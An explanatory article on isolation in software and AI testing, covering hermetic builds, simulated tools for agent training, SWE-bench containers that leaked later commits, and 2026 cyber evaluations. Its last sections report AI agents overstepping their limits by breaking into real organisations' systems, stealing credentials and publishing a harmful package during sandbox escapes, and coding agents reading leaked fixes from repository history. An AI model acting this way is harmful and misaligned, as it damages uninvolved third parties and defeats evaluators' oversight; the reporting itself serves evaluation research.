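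3. **Download outside files in separate steps.** Check each file against a hash recorded beforehand, and stop if it doesn't match.
4. **Store a copy of everything you pin.**
5. **Block the network for all other steps.** Make exceptions by name, so that engineers can find and review them.
6. **Show each step only its declared inputs, and keep only its declared outputs.** A full path should not lead to anything else on the machine, which is stricter than Bazel's default.
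7. **Stop if the sandbox can't start.** A weaker sandbox should never replace it silently.
8. **Control who can write to the shared cache.**
9. **Make the hermetic choice the default.** Most engineers will keep whatever setting they are given.
10. **Test the isolation itself.** Bazel's documentation suggests building in a container that holds only the source code and a list of approved tools, so that anything undeclared causes an error. Engineers can also build twice on different machines with the cache off and compare the results. Tereshenkov recommends deliberately blocking outside servers in a trial run, to find out whether the stored copies are complete before a real outage does it.

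## Tool-use training: from live services to simulated ones

A team can make a build hermetic by storing a copy of every outside file, because a file is the same for everyone who requests it. An agent's tools are harder to copy because their replies vary. A weather service's reply depends on the city and date, and a booking service's reply can depend on changes the agent has already made. Within a few years, people who train agents to use tools have moved from live services to recorded replies, and then to replies generated by a language model.

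### From live calls to recorded replies

ToolBench, an early collection of tasks for tool-using agents, took its tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services that programs can call. Agents called thousands of these services live, so their scores depended partly on the services. If a weather service shut down or refused requests for an hour, an agent that chose the right tool and gave it the right city could still fail. Two agents tested a few months apart would also face different services, so nobody could tell how much of the gap between their scores came from the agents.

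In 2024, StableToolBench replaced the live services with stored replies and a language model that simulates the services. More recent projects have similar designs. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls live services impractical for training because of their cost, instability and privacy risks, but gives no figures for this.

Stored replies rely on record-and-replay, which Google uses for services outside a test. When an agent makes a call, the environment looks for a saved request with the same tool and arguments and returns its saved reply.

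The search can fail just because an agent words a request differently. If the recordings include the weather in "Seattle" on 18 April, an agent that asks about "Seattle, WA" gets no match, although the real service would probably treat the two requests alike. More recordings don't help much, since a tool that accepts 1,000 cities and 365 dates has 365,000 possible calls. Without a match, the environment still has to return something. An error message may teach the agent that the service doesn't cover Seattle, the closest saved reply may describe the wrong day, and passing the call to the live service brings back the original problem.

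A recorded reply can be wrong even when the request matches. If an agent looks up an order, cancels it and looks it up again, the two lookups are identical requests. A simple replay returns the same reply to both, so the order still appears to be active. The key used to find the reply omits the cancellation, just as Bazel's key omitted the undeclared compiler, although both affect the result.

A simulated tool is a test double for an agent's tool in which a language model writes the replies. It can answer requests that a stub's author did not foresee, but unlike a fake, it has no database behind it unless someone adds one.

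Yue and colleagues combine the two methods. In their environment, a set of rules first rejects calls that name a nonexistent tool or omit a required argument. The rules also add artificial failures, such as rate limits, so that the agent practices dealing with errors. A cache supplies saved replies, and a language model trained on 241,949 requests and replies from real services answers other valid calls. Their library has 50,011 tools, which means fewer than five recorded exchanges per tool on average, so an agent that explores will often make calls the recordings don't cover.

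The environment also saves the model's replies in the cache. This lowers the cost of training and makes it more repeatable, but a mistake the model makes once can recur in every later attempt.

The researchers' small agent completed 59.9% of ToolBench tasks within two tries, compared with 55.5% for the best system built on the much larger GPT-4.1. But they took the tasks from StableToolBench, so the results don't show how either agent would do with the live services.

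### Training with a language model as the environment

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents Simia, a method that simulates tools without a store of replies. A language model receives the tool descriptions, the expected format, one example transcript and the conversation so far, then writes what the tool might return. In one example, an airline's customer service agent looks up a customer's profile. The simulator has no customer database, and the example transcript contains no such lookup. It uses the details available in a reservation already in the conversation and fills in the rest with plausible data, including a street address in New York and a date of birth.

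Li and colleagues use this ability in two ways. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-5 or o4-mini writes a whole transcript at once, including the customer's requests, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the replies. A smaller model then learns to imitate the agent's part. The researchers expanded about 5,000 existing customer service transcripts to 90,000 this way, and 76 transcripts of office tasks to 30,000. A program checks that the calls are well formed and that the tools exist, but not that the replies are correct.

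The second way is reinforcement learning. The smaller model attempts the task itself while o4-mini answers its tool calls. At the end, o4-mini also judges whether the smaller model completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

The researchers tested the trained models on benchmarks that run separately from the simulator. τ²-Bench covers customer service for an airline and a shop, OfficeBench covers work across several office applications, and AgentBench covers command-line, shopping and web-browsing tasks. The table gives average scores in percent.

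| Model and benchmark | Before training | After the original transcripts only | After simulated transcripts | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-Bench | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ²-Bench | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AgentBench | 32.8 | 40.6 | 42.6 | Not run |

A larger model trained on the simulated customer service transcripts scored 58.9% on τ²-Bench, above GPT-4o's 54.2% but below o4-mini's 63.2%. Skills learned with simulated tools therefore carried over to tools with working implementations.

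It is harder to tell how much the simulated replies contributed. In the imitation stage, a strong model wrote both the agent's actions and the tools' replies, so the smaller model may have gained mainly from copying a better agent. Reinforcement learning is a cleaner test because the smaller model chose its own actions. It added 1.7 to 7 points, a useful gain but much less than the imitation stage added in the same rows.

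The training data also resembled the tests, since the 5,000 original customer service transcripts use the same kinds of airline and shop tasks as τ²-Bench. The results support simulating a tool that the agent will later use, but are weaker evidence about unfamiliar tools. None of the three benchmarks is a live service with real customers or money, so the move from an executed imitation to a live service remains untested here.

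TRUSTEE, a successor described in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), needs less outside material. A single small model, Qwen3-8B, generates the tasks, simulates the user, answers the tool calls and judges the outcome. TRUSTEE takes only the tools' text descriptions from ToolBench and never calls the services. Training starts with clear requests and few tools, and the tasks become harder as the agent's average reward rises.

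Tang and colleagues tested their agents on τ²-Bench and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). (The researchers describe BFCL's "Live" part as single-turn tests, not calls to live services.) After Qwen3-8B trained in an environment simulated by another copy of the model, its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 39.9% to 46.4%. On τ²-Bench, its score rose from 24.0% to 26.0% on airline tasks, from 43.0% to 45.6% on retail tasks and from 15.8% to 17.5% on telecom tasks. These scores are consistent with a test of 50 airline tasks and 114 in each of the other groups, so the gains would be one, three and two tasks. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved on four of the six measures, stayed level on one and fell slightly on another.

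Tang and colleagues also ran Simia's reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. The model's airline score rose to 38.0%, the best any method achieved with it, but its other five scores fell below those of the untrained model, and its multi-turn score on BFCL dropped to 2.0%. This suggests that training in one simulated setting can damage skills needed elsewhere. However, Tang and colleagues were testing a competing method, and Li and colleagues had trained their Simia models on transcripts before starting reinforcement learning. The drop to 2.0% may also be partly due to the format in which the model writes its calls.

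Simulated judges make mistakes too. On 410 transcripts, TRUSTEE's judge agreed with a rule-based scorer 87% of the time, but the scorer rejected 28% of the transcripts that the judge accepted. However, when the researchers read 20 transcripts that the scorer had marked wrong, they found that half were correct.

Tang and colleagues argue that a simulator doesn't have to match the real world. If an agent asks for the weather in Seattle, it hardly matters whether the simulator reports the actual temperature. The agent still has to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the reply correctly. The argument is convincing for lookups, which change nothing. But when an agent cancels a booking, the simulator must record the cancellation, or a later reply may contradict it.

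### How EnvSimBench tests a simulator

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models predict such changes. The researchers started with 191 small environments written as ordinary programs, such as a fund management system and a mobile login system. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini used the tools in each environment for up to 30 steps. The researchers recorded the tool's reply to each call and the stored data before and after it. They chose 400 of these calls, from 167 environments, as samples.

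In the test, the language model takes the tool's place. It receives the complete state before the call, the call itself and the tool's source code, so it doesn't have to remember earlier calls or guess the tool's rules. It must write the tool's reply and list every addition, modification and deletion in the stored data. The test then applies the predicted changes to the original state and compares the result with what the program did.

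They use two measures:

- **Feedback match** is the share of samples for which the predicted reply is identical to the program's reply, character for character.
- **Config match** is the share for which the predicted changes produce exactly the same state as the program.

EnvSimBench is in effect a contract test for simulated tools, because it sends the same call to the simulated tool and to the original. The original environments are also imitations, generated for training rather than run by a company as live services.

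Of the 400 samples, 100 change nothing, either because the call fails or because it is a lookup. The other 300 change between one and twelve items. The table gives the results for seven models in percent.

| Model | Reply matches, nothing changes | State matches, nothing changes | Reply matches, something changes | State matches, something changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 | 100 | 68.7 | 10.0 |
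| Qwen3.5-397B | 83 | 100 | 64.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 | 100 | 75.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78 | 100 | 72.7 | 22.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 99 | 12.0 | 17.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68 | 99 | 21.3 | 22.7 |
| GLM-5 | 77 | 100 | 81.7 | 21.3 |

The near-perfect state scores in the third column are easy to get, because a simulator that never changed anything would score 100% there and 25% on the whole benchmark. The seven models scored between 32.5% and 42.3% overall, so most of their correct results came from cases where the right answer was to leave the data unchanged.

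Claude and MiniMax have low reply scores mainly because of formatting. When a tool should have returned a structured record with an error flag and the message "Security not found", Claude often returned only the message. An agent could probably understand that reply, but it fails the exact comparison.

Accuracy generally falls as a call changes more items. The models predicted the correct state in 36 to 72% of samples with one change, but no model exceeded 4% with five. Liu and colleagues call this drop the state-change cliff, although several models partly recover at seven changes. The recovery comes from repetitive updates. For example, one call blocks ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar, so a model only has to write the same entry ten times. Five unrelated changes are harder because the model has to work out each one from a different part of the code.

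Some mistakes involve invented rules. In one sample, the agent submitted three valid wildlife observations, which the real tool accepted. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected all three for supposedly invalid latitudes such as 38.75. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. In another sample, DeepSeek replied that a task was already complete, although the data it was given listed the task as in progress.

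These errors matter even if, as Tang and colleagues argue, a simulator only has to be consistent. When a simulator's records list a task as unfinished, an agent's call to mark it complete is sensible, and rejecting that call contradicts the records.

### A correct reply with the wrong state behind it

An invented rejection is at least visible in the simulated tool's reply. A correct reply with wrong data behind it is worse, because neither the agent nor a person reading the transcript has any reason to suspect a problem.

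One such error occurred with `verify_otp`, a tool that checks a one-time passcode like those banks send to customers' phones. In this sample, the real tool makes five changes. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 all gave the correct reply but missed the same two changes.

| What should change | Real tool | The three simulators |
|---|---|---|
| The record of attempts | Updated | Updated |
| The mark showing that the code is used | Updated | Updated |
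| The login session | Updated | Updated |
| The mark showing that verification succeeded | Updated | Unchanged |
| The time of the last verification | Updated | Unchanged |

Suppose the agent must next reset the customer's password, which the system allows only after verification. The agent has received a reply confirming the passcode, but the reset fails because the stored data still don't record the verification. If the agent submits the passcode again, the tool rejects it as already used, so the agent can't finish the task even though it did nothing wrong.

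The effect on training depends on the scoring. A judge that reads only the transcript may reward the agent after the first reply and miss the error. Scoring code that inspects the stored data is usually safer, but here it would give the agent no credit for a correct action.

Liu and colleagues write that for four models, 50 to 64% of the state errors on samples with three or more changes came with a correct reply. Their accuracy figures imply a larger share. GLM-5 gave the correct reply on 198 of the 250 samples in this group but reached the correct state on only 42. Even if all 42 correct states came with correct replies, the other 156 correct replies came with a wrong state, which is 75% of GLM-5's 208 state errors. The same calculation gives at least 69% for GPT-5.4, 64% for DeepSeek and 61% for Gemini. The published range fits the share of all 250 samples better than the share of the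 errors, so the researchers may have divided by the wrong total. Either way, at least half of these models' state errors in this group came with a correct reply.

Claude and MiniMax made fewer silent errors because their replies were so often in the wrong format. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could make them safer as simulators, since a monitoring program can detect a mismatch. But a training environment has no real reply to compare with, so the program could check only the format. Correcting the format would then remove the warning but leave the wrong state in place.

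### How much the exact scores prove

Exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Qwen identified all five changes in the passcode example but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. The real tool reads the clock when it runs, which the model can't do. For six of the models, 23 to 28% of failures on samples with three or more changes involved a value of this kind. Even if all those failures were counted as successes, none of the six would exceed about 42% on these samples.

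Only 20 samples involve failed calls, and some of the groups with the most changes contain just four to six samples, where one lucky answer can move a score by about 20 points. To check the pattern, Liu and colleagues created a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes from none to twelve. State accuracy was 53 to 81% for one change, 22 to 39% for two and 1 to 6% for five. It rose to between 6 and 24% for seven, but no model exceeded 10% for eight or more. The general decline looks real, but a builder shouldn't rely on a precise threshold.

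The main results come from models running without reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's state accuracy on calls that change something rose from 10% to 19%. The other six models' state accuracy changed by less than three points, and the best reached only 24.7%. Gemini's reply accuracy on the same calls rose from 72.7% to 86.3%, while its state accuracy rose only from 22.7% to 24.0%. Reasoning seems to have made Gemini's replies more convincing without making its records much more accurate. Newer models may do better.

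EnvSimBench is easier than ordinary simulation in that it supplies the tool's code and the full state. Simia's simulator gets neither and has to infer the state from the conversation. Simia's simulator also doesn't have to match any particular database, so EnvSimBench's scores can't be converted into an error rate for Simia. Each EnvSimBench sample starts from the correct state, so the benchmark doesn't measure how errors accumulate over a long task.

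Training a model specifically for simulation helps a little. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on 6,230 examples from environments outside the benchmark. It scored 45.3% overall on state, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models, but almost all of its gain came from calls with four or fewer changes. When they used it in place of several large models in EnvScaler, a system that generates training environments, the number of environments that passed a quality check rose from 191 to 204, at less than a tenth of the cost. They acknowledge that the check is circular because it overlaps with the small model's training data.

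These results are consistent with the gains from Simia and TRUSTEE, because an agent can learn to choose tools and fill in arguments even from a simulator that keeps poor records. None of these papers measures how much more an agent would learn if the same simulator kept its records correctly, or which bad habits the agent picks up from the errors.

### Simulators written as code

If a builder has a tool's code, as in EnvSimBench, running it makes more sense than asking a language model to predict what it would do. The builder of an imitation Slack or Instagram doesn't have the service's code, but a language model can write a program that imitates the service. That program then keeps the records during training, instead of the model.

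*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 services, including Slack, Instagram, Notion and the office platform Lark, to test agents on personal accounts without using anybody's real data. The researchers first set up test accounts on the real services, and people wrote valid calls for every tool. A language model then altered those calls to make invalid ones, for instance by omitting a required field, using the wrong type of value or combining contradictory arguments. The researchers sent both kinds of call to the live services and recorded the replies.

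A language model used these recordings to write a Python program for each tool. The program reads and updates a file of invented data, which for Lark includes users, their calendars and the events in each calendar. If an agent adds a meeting, the program checks that the calendar exists, then saves the meeting so that later calls can find it. Each program is therefore a fake in the usual software-testing sense.

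A replay of the calendar tool can return only recorded meetings, while the program contains a general rule and so can accept a meeting with a new title and time. The rule may be wrong for cases the recordings don't cover, but the program will apply it the same way each time, and an engineer can read and correct it.

Wang and colleagues checked the programs against 50 real exchanges with Lark, covering all 14 of its tools. Half of the calls had succeeded on the real service and half had failed. Before each comparison, the researchers rebuilt the data the real service had held at the time. Otherwise, a program might have rejected a call only because a particular user was missing. They also tested a simulator based on the documentation alone.

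| Simulator | Valid calls accepted | Invalid calls rejected | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |
| Based on documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |

The second simulator did little better than chance. Wang and colleagues explain that documentation often omits hidden restrictions and error handling. The cloud emulators also went wrong in these areas. The recorded calls made a large difference, and they include deliberate mistakes, which engineers might not think to record.

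The 94% measures how often the program and the real service agree on success or failure, not whether they make the same changes to the data, so it isn't comparable with EnvSimBench's figures. The programs' replies also resembled the real ones much more closely than the other simulator's did, but the measure was similarity of wording, so a receipt with the wrong amount could still score well. With only 50 exchanges, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. It could be even lower for new calls if any of the 50 exchanges were also used to write the programs.

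Even so, this check involves a real service with real users, unlike the tests of Simia, TRUSTEE and EnvSimBench. It tests the simulator rather than an agent trained in it, so it doesn't show that training would carry over to the live service. Like any contract test, it also needs repeating whenever Lark changes a tool.

More reliable records don't guarantee a better agent. Tang and colleagues compared TRUSTEE with training in EnvScaler's environments, which run as code. EnvScaler did better on four of six measures with Qwen3-4B, but TRUSTEE did better on all six with Qwen3-8B. Training the larger model took 30 hours with TRUSTEE and 170 with EnvScaler. The two methods also differ in their tasks, judge and order of difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of accurate records. The benchmark scores don't show whether either agent learned to distrust a correct confirmation or to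 repeat an action that had already worked.

A builder can use different methods for different parts of an environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists combinations of code and language models among the promising directions and describes the evaluation of fidelity as under-researched. In the sock shop, ordinary code could keep track of stock, orders and payments, while a language model wrote the product reviews and customer support messages. If the model made a mistake, the agent might read an odd review, but the scoring code would still find the right number of socks in the order.

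## Coding benchmarks: sealed containers that held the answers

An environment for coding agents needs little simulation, because a coding agent's real tools (a file editor, a command line and the project's own tests) all fit on one machine. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, gives agents real software bugs to fix inside containers. Its history shows that isolation also depends on what the builder puts in the container.

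### How a task is built

Each of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks pairs a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub with the change a programmer later made to fix the bug. For each task, the builders reset the project's repository, which holds its code and the record of earlier versions, to the commit just before the fix. They put it in a Docker container with a suitable version of Python and the packages the project needs. The agent receives the repository and the bug report, and edits the code.

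OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The programmer's fix, which the benchmark uses as its reference, makes the function stop early if the username or password is missing. An agent may write the change differently, as long as it passes two sets of tests that it can't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after the fix. The second set already passes and should still pass, which catches an agent that breaks something else.

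Many developers report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers reviewed in 2024.

### What the containers fixed

At first, people who ran SWE-bench installed each task's packages on their own machines, so the same answer could pass on one computer and fail on another. In June 2024 the maintainers introduced a Docker image for each task, a stored set of files that anyone can use to start identical containers. According to SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024), the reference fix then passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks.

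An image fixes the package versions only once somebody has built it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, points out that SWE-bench's build instructions generally don't pin those versions. The instructions for one group of Django tasks, for example, require version 3.3.2 or later of a package. Two people who follow the same instructions a year apart may therefore get different images, and the build may fail if a package is no longer available. Epoch AI managed to build 2,290 of the 2,294 images and published them so that others wouldn't have to build their own.

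### What still decays

A stored image doesn't help if the tests need the internet. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes training coding agents with the network blocked, excludes nine Verified tasks because their tests contact live websites, for instance to upload a file to a public test service or to check that links work. Agents had solved all nine with network access, but every offline attempt timed out, regardless of the code the agent wrote.

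Allowing network access doesn't fully solve the problem. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, describes a test that fails because a page on w3.org now refuses the request. The same task is one of *Arctic-SWE*'s nine. A container also normally reads the real clock, so a test that contains an expiry date would start failing on that date.

Several groups have counted tasks that no longer work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the tasks Epoch excluded. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) covers three benchmarks that ask agents to make code faster. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audits Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

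| Benchmark | Who checked | What they counted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI | Don't run reliably on its machines | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | *Arctic-SWE* | Excluded from scoring | 17 of 500 (3.4%) |
| SWE-bench Pro (sample) | Ding and colleagues | Reference fix fails even in the baseline setup | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |
| GSO | *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* | Reference fix gives no usable result | 4 of 102 (3.9%) |
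| SWE-Perf | The same paper | The same | 2 of 140 (1.4%) |
| SWE-fficiency | The same paper | The same | 0 of 498 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Buchanan and colleagues | Need any kind of repair | 28 of 89 (31%) |

Terminal-Bench looks much worse partly because Buchanan and colleagues counted every kind of defect. The most common was a mismatch between the instructions and the tests. Changes in packages, public services or web pages affected 12 of the 28 tasks (43%), or 13% of the benchmark. That is still high for a benchmark released only months earlier, after people had reviewed it and tried to break it.

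The repairs changed scores more than rankings. Based on the trend across 19 agents, an agent that scored 60% before the repairs would score about 64 or 65% afterwards. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained over 7 points more than the trend and rose three places, while the two weakest agents' scores fell slightly.

Buchanan and colleagues used language models to look for defects, but the cheaper models often gave conflicting answers about which tasks had decayed. They therefore relied on rerunning each task's reference solution. This check works like a contract test, and it misses any change that doesn't affect that solution.

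In SWE-bench Verified, decay seems to affect few results. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 old evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and uses test scores to choose between versions. When they rebuilt the images, 16 results changed (0.83%), and the best version stayed the same. Laboratories also leave out different tasks, which may be a bigger problem. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. But Epoch AI calculates that its own exclusions would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

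### When the seal is too tight

Builders can avoid live downloads by storing a task's required packages in its container. But if they store only the packages the reference fix uses, they may reject a correct answer that uses a different one.

Ding and colleagues tested this on Go tasks from SWE-bench Pro in which the reference fix had changed the project's packages. They reran 15 agent-written fixes that had passed the official tests, with only the reference fix's packages available. Six failed, and all six passed again once the researchers added the missing packages. On one task, three models had each chosen a version of a library that the reference fix didn't use.

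The researchers had picked these tasks because they were likely to show the problem, so six in 15 is not a typical rate. In a broader sample, just turning off the network caused none of the 59 fixes it could have affected to be rejected, although a sample that small can't rule out a rate of a few percent. When this kind of error happens in training, the agent gets no reward for correct work.

### The later history

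To make a task's container, the builders copied the project's whole repository, including every commit up to the day of the copy. They then reset the files to a commit from before the fix and removed the link to GitHub, but later commits, including the fix itself, could remain in the repository's stored history.

Epoch AI raised this possibility while working on its images. It thought an agent should see a project's past, as a human developer would, but not what came after the fix. It considered the problem unlikely with the models of the time, and it left the history unchanged so that its images would match the official ones.

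In September 2025, a researcher at Meta reported on SWE-bench's public issue tracker that agents had found fixes in this way. One agent, working on the testing tool pytest, noted that later versions had already fixed the fault and set out to apply the same fix. The report gave a few examples but no count.

The maintainers replied that they had included code to hide later history and had wrongly believed it was enough. They released new containers without the relevant commits. They estimated that the fault had affected a tiny fraction of runs, mostly by recent models, but they had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old runs. They also began work on a website to make the agents' runs easier for outsiders to read.

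Two months later, a SWE-bench maintainer compared submitted answers with the reference fixes in a post (2025). On average, 6.7% of a submission's answers to Verified tasks contained the reference fix exactly, ignoring comments. The highest rate was 13%, apart from one submission at 78.7% that turned out to be a mistaken upload. The maintainers planned to question any submission above 20%. This check would expose wholesale copying, but not an agent that looked up a few answers or rewrote them in its own style. Some exact matches are innocent, since a one-line fault may have only one sensible fix.

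Later measurements suggest that "tiny" is the wrong word for newer models. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the clean-up code had worked only on Python projects, so it had left the later history in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. The researchers tested eight models on its 300 tasks before and after removing that history. No model scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 dropped by 8 points, or 24 tasks, which probably isn't chance. Kimi 2.6 dropped by 5 points and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2, though a drop of 2 could be chance.

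Builders now remove the commit history in two ways. Epoch AI deletes everything after the original fault report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, replaces the whole history with a single commit before the agent starts. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a benchmark that does the same, because an older commit may already contain the answer if a fault has returned after an earlier repair. Using a single commit makes the task safer to score but less like real work, where a developer would be right to look at older commits.

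### Declared, pinned and wrong to include

In build terms, the repository was a properly declared input. Its commits have fixed contents, and every agent that used the same image received the same copy. The container could have blocked the network and met every other rule for a hermetic build, and still have been useless as a test, because the answer was already inside it.

A benchmark builder must declare every input and also decide whether the agent should be able to see it. An unnecessary file in a build sandbox usually does no harm, because the compiler reads only what the code refers to, but an agent can open any file it can reach.

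The cutoff has to be a date as well as a list of files, because unpinned packages could cause a similar leak. An image built today for a bug from 2019 could install a newer package that already contains the fix. Before using a task, a builder could search the finished image for text from the reference fix or ask an agent to look for the answer.

### Answers the models already knew

Removing the history doesn't help if a model saw the fix during training. SWE-bench's projects are public, and AI developers train models on public code. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a snippet of the Django login report, the model named the right file and function and reproduced the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did much the same on other tasks.

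*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tested whether models had memorized the benchmark by giving them only the fault report and asking which file contained the fault. The best model named the right file up to 76% of the time. Some reports probably contain enough clues for a good guess, so the figure isn't a direct measure of memory.

The two problems need different remedies. A builder can delete the later history, run the agent again and measure the difference, as *Claw-SWE-Bench* did. Changing the container doesn't remove answers the model has memorized, so the builder needs tasks that the model hasn't seen.

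### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to stop too. It said that the benchmark had flawed tests and that models had seen answers in training.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the full benchmark, because OpenAI chose the audited tasks for o3's inconsistent results.

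In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

One of OpenAI's two reasons concerns the hidden tests, which are part of the agent environment, but it doesn't concern the container. The other concerns what the models had learned. OpenAI didn't cite the later history or decaying packages.

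Its two reasons can reinforce each other. Another Django task has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a later version had added it. A model that hadn't seen those notes in training could write a reasonable fix and still fail, so the flawed test partly measures what the model has seen before.

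OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer signs of memorised answers. Its builders had taken more care with the containers. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), professional engineers set them up, and the team ran the reference tests several times to check that they passed consistently. These checks show that a correct answer will pass, but they don't detect an answer already in the container. In June 2026, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues) reported that SWE-bench Pro's public containers also kept later history, which had raised some models' scores by up to 6.9 points.

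## Cyber evaluations in 2026 that reached real systems

SWE-bench left the answers inside the container. In 2026, the fault in several tests of hacking ability was instead a way out of the environment, which AI agents used to attack organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

Developers run cyber evaluations before releasing a model to learn what it could do for an attacker. In the usual format, called capture the flag, the evaluator builds an imitation company network and hides a piece of secret text (the flag) on one of its machines, and the agent has to break in and find it. An open connection might only make a payment test flaky, but an agent instructed to attack can use one to harm strangers.

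### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

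All six runs involved environments from Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But it did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed this until the review. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

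| Model | Runs | How the exercise met the real world | What the model did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional company shared its name with a real domain | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A document in the exercise referred to PyPI, the real public registry for Python software | Published a harmful package, which 15 real systems installed | Suspected that the internet was real, then decided it was simulated |
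| An internal research model | 1 | Its assigned target had shut down | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the company was real and stopped |

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had an open connection, and a run without one couldn't have reached a real system. The small share of six runs in 141,006 therefore doesn't show how often Claude behaves well with an open connection.

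In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the July search had missed. It also reported that the environment had switched off the research model's target after 24 hours, although the agents in these incidents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into somebody else's machine. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as these four.

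### How a false statement turned real systems into props

An agent that reads "you have no internet access" can infer that anything it reaches must be part of the exercise. If it then finds a working company website, it can conclude that somebody built the site for the test. The site's realism isn't evidence against this, because builders of cyber evaluations add realistic details on purpose. Testers normally want high-fidelity test doubles, but here high fidelity made real systems look like good doubles.

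Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and it assumed the year 2026 on the machines' clocks was staged. When automated scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

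The research model spent longer on the question and ran its own checks. Its reasoning raised the possibility that the whole evaluation ran in a "HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the world, which is roughly what the builders should have provided. Both models correctly believed they were being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, but they were wrong about which machines belonged to the test.

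The false statement explains Opus 4.7's behaviour less well. That model wrote that it had found a real website with real users. It carried on because the company had the right name and was reachable from the exercise, which it took as permission. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. For these two models, the lack of limits in the prompt on where they could look probably mattered more. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that, according to Irregular, the instructions for the name-match exercise did include the target's name and internal addresses, but giving an agent those details doesn't tell it that everything else is off limits.

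### Operational failure or alignment failure

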